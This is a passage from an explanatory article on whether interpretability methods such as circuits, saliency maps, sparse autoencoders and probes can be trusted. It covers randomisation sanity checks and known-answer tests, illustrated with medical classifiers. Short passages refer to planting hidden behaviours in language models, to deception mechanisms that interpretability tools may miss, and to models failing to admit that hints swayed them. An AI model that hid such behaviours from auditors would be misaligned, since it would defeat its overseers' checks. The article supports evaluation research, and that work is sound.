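| Estimation error: chance or too little data distorts the result | A rerun with different sample images gives a different circuit | Repeat the analysis, report the spread and correct for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A straight line stands in for a risk that rises and then falls | Report the remaining error, or allow other kinds of explanation |
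| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits each reproduce the diagnosis | Ask the model more questions, or restrict which explanations count |
| Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read chest drains from the activations, so the researcher says the classifier uses them | Measure what the claim is about, and compare with suitable control networks |

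The doctor was wrong about g because she drew a conclusion about a small change from a score that measured the difference from the baseline. Collecting more data reduces estimation error, but it can't by itself resolve non-identifiability.

One cause of non-identifiability is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, if every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a dataset also shows a chest drain, the classifier's outputs fit equally well with it detecting drains or collapsed lungs. Underspecification mainly affects attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons* also reports that people can change a model's attributions without changing its predictions. The main remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by permitting only simple probes.

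The other cause is overdetermination, where the model actually contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on internal components, and researchers need more varied interventions to deal with it.

### Explanations as stand-ins for the model

To make these problems precise, *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions in place of the real one. A researcher has to choose the questions and how much each one counts, the admissible forms of explanation (such as circuits or short formulas), and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

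L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if one admissible explanation has a lower L than all the others.

The paper works through a tiny model with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits, and a circuit's prediction is what the model would output if every component outside the circuit were set to 0. The table gives the errors when X is 0 half the time. The first error column covers one question, what the model outputs for each X. The second gives equal weight to that question and two more: what the model outputs when a researcher forces A to 1, and what it outputs when she forces B to 1.

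| Circuit | Error on ordinary outputs | Error with interventions added |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A only | 0 | 0.17 |
| B only | 0 | 0.17 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the model's ordinary outputs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Choosing the simplest explanation makes matters worse, because it discards the correct circuit, which uses both, and leaves a tie between the other two. Interventions identify the correct circuit. For example, when the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

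If the output were a harmful behaviour and a developer had found only A, she might disable A and announce that she had removed the behaviour, even though B would still produce it.

Here the useful interventions are obvious. But in a large network, backup mechanisms may work only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem. The framework also doesn't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour her preferred explanation, but it requires her to report the choice. When several explanations remain, she should report all of them.

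### How many circuits one behaviour can have

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested possible circuits by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

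A neuron in a circuit might be carrying out a logical step such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". In a network with six hidden neurons, each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 535.8 combinations of such steps. Across all the circuits, that makes about 45,500 explanations of the network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the steps in each. To check a match, they replaced the activity in those parts with activity from other inputs and saw whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. This check is more demanding than the one for circuits, but it still didn't narrow the possible explanations to one.

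When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is in practice, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and some of the 85 probably overlap heavily. The networks are also very small. Méloux and colleagues did train a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but even that network is far simpler than a language model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

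Later work suggests that the problem of multiple possible explanations shrinks in some cases but does not disappear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pre-trained language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. It tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is a problem for safety because people are especially likely to want an explanation when a model's confidence is low.

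*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) claims to prove that one behaviour can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The intuition is that a network has far more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs. Suppose 20 components each add between 0 and 1 to a total. They form 1,048,576 subsets, but if differences below 0.001 don't affect the model's decision, only about 20,000 totals are worth distinguishing. At least one of those totals must therefore be shared by more than 50 subsets.

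Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having several explanations of a model may be harmless if each one lets people predict and control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions for every experiment. Two circuits, however, may produce the same outputs on the inputs that researchers tried and different outputs on new ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they look for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

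Circuits can therefore still be evidence despite non-identifiability. A developer can claim that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour on the inputs she tested, but she needs further assumptions to claim that it is the mechanism behind the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), a position paper, lists several that researchers commonly leave unstated. Two of them are that the circuit includes every route by which the input affects the output, and that overwriting a component doesn't activate a normally inactive route.

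Some of these assumptions are testable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a circuit can change substantially when researchers replace the examples used to find it with others that have the same meaning. The paper offers mathematical guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under such changes. This stability is useful, but it does not show that the circuit is the only possible explanation.

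### Explanations that come with a proof

A logic-based explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Finding one doesn't require settling which mechanism is the real one. Suppose a triage model flags any patient who has low oxygen, or who has both a fever and a cough. For a patient with a fever, a cough and normal oxygen, the explanation is "fever and cough". Dropping either symptom would lose the guarantee.

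For a patient with all three symptoms, the model's output has two such explanations, "fever and cough" and "low oxygen". They don't conflict, because each is only a set of features that is enough for that output. A logic-based explanation is also faithful by construction, so a safety case could use it without separate evidence that the method works on this model. But the guarantee covers only the model's output, which can still be a wrong diagnosis.

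These guarantees are hard to check because they cover so many combinations of features. If 20 yes-or-no features are left free, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Programs called solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast in every case for neural networks. Full guarantees are therefore most practical for decision trees and small networks. For larger networks, researchers can limit the claim to small changes around one input, for example that the diagnosis stays the same if no pixel outside the lung changes by more than 1%. Such a guarantee wouldn't cover a new scanner that changes the whole image by more than that. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents work toward provable guarantees for circuits as well.

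A hospital would often prefer a guarantee of the model's overall accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a model's internals to prove such a guarantee. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so showed that the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

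Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a similar figure with less work. They found that each model gives a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies the numbers with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They could therefore prove that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, it is also right on more complicated ones. The proof assumed that any part of the model their explanation left out behaved in the most harmful way possible.

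| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement that reduces worst-case error | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more, because they rely on simplifications that don't quite match the model.

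A mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee here, because the proof is valid for any model of this design. A mistaken explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy, so the guarantee can also measure how faithful the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those whose simplification matched the model more closely gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this approach to grade explanations obtained by other methods.

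Compact proofs are hard to use on larger models because small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose 10,000 components each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1, upwards or downwards at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 10. But a proof has to allow for every error going in the same direction, which gives a total of 1,000. If an error of up to 50 wouldn't change the model's answer, the answer is almost certainly right, but the proof can't establish that. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single-layer network, where one simplification left so much possible error that the guarantee became useless. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst case, which would be easier but would no longer give a proof.

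Even a proof that worked for large networks would need an exact definition of a right answer and of the inputs the model will receive. Both are easy to write down when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write a formula for which chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, or for how often each possible X-ray will turn up at a given hospital. The hospital could prove something about the model's performance on a fixed collection of labelled X-rays, but would still have to argue that its future patients resemble the people in that collection.

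## Tests that apply explanation methods to randomised models

Mathematical limits apply to whole classes of explanation methods, but a hospital also needs to know whether a particular method works on a particular network. A randomisation test is an easy first check. A researcher runs the method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights, then compares the explanations. The copy has the same layers and receives the same inputs, but it has learned nothing about the task. If the two explanations look much the same, they must come from something the networks share, such as the input image or the arrangement of layers, so they are not evidence of what the trained model learned.

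If someone replaced the X-ray classifier's weights with random numbers and the heat map still covered the lung, the map could not support the developer's claim that the classifier had learned to use the lung.

### The dead salmon

The dead salmon in Bennett and colleagues' 2009 study seemed to respond to emotions only because the researchers deliberately skipped the correction for making many comparisons. Scanning software divides a brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a response. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a scan of 10,000 voxels of pure noise will show about 500 false responses. The correction makes each test much stricter, for example by dividing the 5% by 10,000.

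*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the false brain activity found in a scan of a dead salmon as the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons removes it. Random neural networks can produce effects that are far too large to be chance and that survive any such correction, because much of an input's structure passes through layers of random weights. It is therefore more useful to compare a trained network's results with those of a random network than with pure chance.

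### Saliency maps on random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A very simple model shows why a map should depend on the weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, is the pair (w₁, w₂). If a researcher replaces the trained weights (3, 0.5) with (−1, 2), the explanation also becomes (−1, 2), as it should, because the model now does something different.

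In one test, Adebayo and colleagues started at a trained network's output and randomised the weights layer after layer until nothing learned remained. In another, they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone. In a third, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its examples but can't learn any real connection between images and labels, so its explanation maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. The team compared maps by eye and with numerical measures of similarity, including whether the two maps ranked the pixels in the same order. The networks ranged from a small one for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs.

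Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed both the weight test and the label test. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes both as essentially edge detectors. On a chest X-ray, they would highlight the ribs and the outline of the lungs regardless of what the classifier had learned, and a radiologist might well find the result convincing.

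This finding mattered because researchers had often chosen saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual assessment alone can mislead.

### Whether the test was fair

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), objected that the result depends on the images as well as the method. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a trained network should rely on the object, and a random network will also respond mostly to it because there is little else in the picture. The two networks' saliency maps will then look alike even if both are accurate.

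To tell these explanations apart, Yona and Greenfeld built images with more than one object, such as a handwritten digit next to a geometric shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared their maps with those from a random network. An accurate method now had to produce different maps for the same image. Guided backpropagation did so, highlighting the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both maps looked different from the random network's. Plain gradients also passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

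Binder and colleagues (2023) objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network is randomised. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones as they were, and whatever activates the lower layers strongly will probably still have a strong effect on the output, so a faithful map should change only in part. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps do very well on the test.

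The objections weaken the verdict on guided backpropagation but don't overturn the original finding. The method's maps contain some information about the model, since they highlighted the digit or the shape, depending on the model, when an image contained both. But on ordinary images, that information was hard to distinguish from the edges that the method highlights for any network. A doctor looking at a single map of an X-ray can't tell which parts of it depend on the classifier.

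Researchers still use the original tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists them among the standard ways to evaluate saliency methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects in a picture. In the 2023 study, the quality of the explanations also depended on the detector, and those for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. A pass or a failure therefore applies to a particular combination of method, model and images. A hospital that wanted to rely on heat maps would have to repeat the test with its own classifier and its own X-rays, preferably ones that show more than the lung, so that the map could highlight something else.

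### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

A saliency map can be compared with the image it explains, but sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to inspect, so researchers judge them by automatic scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether those scores depend on the language model having learned anything.

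They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | They replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average size and spread |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but they kept the table that turns each word into numbers |
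| Step 0 | They used the model as it stood before training began |
| Control | They kept the trained model but fed it fresh random noise in place of each word |

To score a feature, Heap and colleagues gave a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, passages that activated it and had Llama write a description of the feature. Llama then saw passages with certain words marked and had to decide from the description alone whether those words activated the feature. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and the researchers averaged them over 100 features from each SAE.

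In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The random versions also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reproduced the activations. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training text on two of the models, and when they varied the number of features.

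The features of the random and trained models differed. One feature from a random model responded to the word "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Such a feature is easy to describe and score, but it detects a string of letters rather than an idea. In the trained model, a feature from layer 8 responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

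Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread over more words. It is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. In random models, entropy stayed low, and the features that responded to many words tended to have poor descriptions. So the trained models did contain more abstract features, but the average score did not show this.

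It may seem odd that a random network has any describable features at all. One possible reason is that text is already sparse, in the sense that any passage uses only a few of the many words and topics there are. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, written x = D·z, where z is mostly zeros. A layer of random weights R turns it into

R·x = (R·D)·z

The directions are different, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps could make their inputs look even sparser. They did not determine whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

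Not every study gets this result. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a fork by a knight, doesn't correspond to one symbol the way an idea in text often corresponds to one word. They also cite an earlier study of single-layer language models in which automatic scores did distinguish trained models from random ones.

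The SAE researchers Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the results were valid but that the automatic scoring procedure explained some of them, according to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. This account is second-hand, but Heap and colleagues' own data also suggest that the scoring is partly responsible. They trained some deliberately poor SAEs, with few features and only four active at a time. These reproduced the activations much less well, yet their interpretability scores were about the same. A score that barely changes when the SAE is poor probably won't change much when the model is random either. The reply defends SAEs, but it leaves developers with no reason to cite the score.

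### Sparse autoencoders that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

They began with artificial data in which they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four popular SAE designs on this data, giving each one the true number of features and the true number active at once. They measured explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the data that the SAE reproduces, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect copy. They also measured recovery, which is how closely the nearest SAE feature points in the same direction as a true one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular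 ones.

When all features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance. That would normally pass for fairly good reproduction, but BatchTopK had matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. TopK allows a fixed number of active features for each data point, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit made it harder for TopK to reproduce the data in some other way.

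Real features vary in how common they are, so in a second version the most common feature appeared in about 1 data point in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were common. This matters for safety because the mechanisms people most want to find, such as one for deceiving users, may be active very rarely. An SAE could reproduce a model's activations well without having a feature for any of these mechanisms.

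Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with related features. TopK again did best, and the other three again recovered features poorly despite explaining most of the variance.

For real language models nobody has a list of the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides which features are active for a given input, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They made three baselines:

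- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training can adjust only the threshold for activation and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to where they began.

They trained all of these on the activations of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and Meta's Llama-3-8B. The main comparison covers four measures. Interpretability is again how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description. Probing finds the one feature that best tracks a concept, such as whether a review is positive, and measures how well it classifies new examples. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken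 in Paris.

Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures compare the best baseline with the trained SAE on each measure: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three. The fuller results for one design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma look like this:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
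| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result casts the most doubt on the usual scores. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would score, features with entirely fixed random directions achieved most of the improvement that trained features did. This is probably because each SAE for Gemma had 73,728 features, and a researcher who picks the best of so many will find a match for almost any concept by luck.

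Editing scores should be measured from 0.5, because an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The score averages whether the intended fact changed, where such an edit gets 0, and whether the other facts stayed the same, where it gets 1. In Llama, one baseline with no explained variance and chance-level probing still scored 0.49 for editing, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5, so editing does distinguish the trained SAE from the frozen decoder.

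The test does not distinguish a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the soft-frozen one, but the soft-frozen SAE is only partly random, because training can move its directions a limited distance from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within that distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a partial match is still possible. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn about 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned something real about the model. Raising the required similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 limits such a partial match to about 0.31. With this tighter limit, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to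 0.64. This suggests that small adjustments are enough for good scores, but it doesn't show that the adjustments are meaningless.

Trained SAEs also outperformed the randomised versions more often than the headline result implies. Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times and made 30 statistical comparisons per measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in the others.

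Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines beside it and report the gap on each measure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applied the same idea to reproducibility by comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds. When computing power was limited, the similarity between their directions was within 1.5% of that between random directions, even though the reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving.

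### Testing a probe against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* turns such comparisons into a general statistical test. In its example, the researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to predict from its activations whether each sentence was positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing, although the randomised network had learned nothing about language.

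The likely reason is that a random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time. If "boring" always pushes the activations in roughly one direction, a probe can learn from the labels to associate that direction with bad reviews, even though the network only preserves information about which words appeared.

To test a finding, the researcher computes a score for the trained network, such as the probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B random networks. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well, is

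p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate, and probes on 7 of 100 random networks are at least as accurate. Then p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks can be enough to get below the threshold, because if none of their probes is as accurate as the trained network's, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

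*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
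| Location of named places, in a small Pythia model | Much better, even before the first layer | The last layers are clearly better |

The probe's accuracy on sentiment is not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, because the words themselves already contain most of what the probe needs. The result doesn't rule out that BERT has learned about it. In the test on places, the random networks kept the trained model's table of word representations. That table alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on the table slightly. The difference between the trained and random networks was far beyond chance, but the table already contained most of the geographical information.

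The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained word embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. A comparison can also be too easy to beat. If Heap and colleagues had compared trained models only with the control that received noise instead of words, the automatic scores would have looked excellent.

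### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a randomisation test is a minimum condition. It shows that an explanation depends on the weights, but not that it describes them correctly. A method that used the weights only to generate a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because the pattern would be different for every network. SHAP scores also change when the weights do, yet a doctor who used them to predict the effect of a small change in a measurement could still do no better than guessing.

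A failed test means different things depending on what the researcher compared. If the explanations stay the same when the model is randomised, as the guided backpropagation maps did on ordinary photographs, they can't support a claim about what the model learned. If only a score stays the same, the problem may be the score. Heap and colleagues' trained and random models had similar scores but visibly different features, so a trained model's features may be meaningful even though the score isn't evidence that they are.

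A claim that 90% of an SAE's features are interpretable means little without the figure for a random baseline. If the baseline reaches 87%, only the three-point difference could be evidence of something learned in training, and the developer would need repeated runs to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

A probe used only as a detector doesn't need to pass a randomisation test. If a probe on a random network caught the X-ray classifier's mistakes equally well, the hospital could still use its alarm, though it would have a reason to build a simpler one that works directly from the X-ray image. The result would undermine the probe only as evidence that the classifier itself represents when it is likely to be wrong.

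## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

A randomisation test can't show that an explanation is right. To show that, researchers need a model they already understand, and they usually build one. For example, a hospital could stamp a small letter in the corner of every old X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and train a classifier on the stamped films. If the classifier then reports a collapsed lung on any film with the letter, the hospital knows that the classifier relies on the letter and that a heat map highlighting the lung is wrong.

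Barez and colleagues describe growing demands for falsifiable interpretability claims. Known-answer tests are one of the few ways to prove such a claim false, and researchers use four main designs.

| How researchers make the answer known | What they count | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| They insert a misleading cue into training images | Whether the explanation marks the cue, in models that use it and models that don't | Roughly, sensitivity and false alarms for that kind of cue |
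| They set a network's weights by hand | Whether the explanation matches the calculation | Agreement on a toy |
| They train a language model to have a hidden behaviour | How often an investigator identifies the behaviour | Sensitivity for behaviours planted in that way |
| They add a hint to a question and then remove it | Whether the model admits that the hint changed its answer | Sensitivity and, if some hints changed nothing, false alarms |

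### Misleading cues in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. A correct saliency map for this network should mark the background and leave out the animal.

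Researchers scored 15 attribution methods by how closely each map resembled an answer key, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a strict key that marked only the background. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a looser key, but that key includes the method's own map of the same background without an animal, so a method can score well just by marking the same patches of sky with or without the animal. One method, VarGrad, scored 0.98 against the looser key and 0.075 against the strict one. The strict key is also imperfect, since a network may rely on only part of the sky.

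The maps were less useful to people than these scores suggest. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a classifier that relied on the background, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

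Participants were much firmer about a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. The maps could not have helped much, because a training image's map looked much the same whether its label had been right or wrong. They relied mainly on the classifier's wrong predictions.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird test, the researchers knew to check the background. A hospital that buys a classifier usually doesn't know which cue to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore tested known and unknown cues separately. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the patient's stage of growth. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

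To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the target class and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network flawed if the cue moved more than 85% of the images, and sound if each of the cues moved fewer than 10%.

Researchers need to check that a network uses the cue they inserted, because it can ignore the cue and use the real medical signs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) deals with this by changing the labels as well as the images. Suppose researchers label X-rays by tossing a coin and then add a watermark to every film labelled "ill". Nothing else in the films predicts the label, so a network that gets more than half of new films right, when they are labelled and marked the same way, must be using the watermark.

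The scores below are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, again on a scale of similarity from 0 to 1.

| Method | Flawed network: map compared with the tag | Sound network: map compared with the tag | Flawed and sound networks' maps compared, no tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
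| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation tests, was best at marking the tag when the network used it, but also the most likely to mark it when the network did not, as expected of a method that highlights edges. A method is useful for finding flaws only if its maps differ between flawed and sound networks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the tag slightly more for the sound network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71), so a marked tag would not have helped a tester identify the flawed network. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some attribution methods are especially prone to such false alarms.

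The last column simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. With guided backpropagation, the flawed network's maps looked much like the sound network's. The other methods' maps differed between the two networks, but a hospital with one suspect classifier has no sound network to compare it with, and two networks' maps can differ for harmless reasons. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could definitively reveal an unknown cue. All the attribution methods also struggled with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion about unknown cues, arguing that some explanations may reveal them.

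The 2022 study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, but it can't test for a concept that nobody has thought of.

The same was true when 200 people used the methods to judge dog classifiers. Without a warning about possible cues, no group conclusively rejected the flawed classifier. The median rating was 3 among people given any of three kinds of explanation and 4 among those given only the predictions. After a warning, only the people using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

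Explanations can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But anyone with a particular cue in mind can also add it to some images and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to check their networks. That test is more direct than a heat map, and it also works for cues that a map can't show clearly, such as blur.

### Networks with a calculation set by hand

An inserted cue leaves some doubt about the right answer, since a trained network may combine the cue with other parts of the image. *AttributionLab* (2023) removes the doubt by using entirely synthetic settings, in which the researcher designs the network as well as the data. A tiny example shows how this works:

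f(a, b, c) = max(0, a + b − 1)

Suppose a model takes as input whether a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. It outputs 1 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The rash has no effect on the output, so any explanation method that gives it a nonzero importance score wrongly treats it as relevant.

For a patient with both a fever and a cough, the plain gradient correctly scores those symptoms 1 each and the rash 0. For a patient with no symptoms, it scores all three 0, because slightly increasing any of them would leave the output at 0. These zeros are correct about the effect of small changes but misleading about which symptoms the network uses. So even when researchers know every weight, they have to decide what the explanation should tell them before they can judge whether it is right.

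Researchers can test circuit-finding methods in the same way, by translating a short program into a network's weights and checking whether the method finds the parts that carry out each step. However, Méloux and colleagues found that even a small network can contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour, so a method might score lower for returning a valid circuit that isn't the one the researcher had in mind.

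*AttributionLab* acknowledges that its test settings may look primitive compared with real data and trained networks, and recommends them as a laboratory check before a method is used. If a method fails in such a simple setting, that is a good reason not to rely on it until someone explains the failure. Success is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because each part of a hand-built network can have one clear job, while trained networks also contain the messy, half-learned habits that Nanda describes.

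### Language models with a planted behaviour

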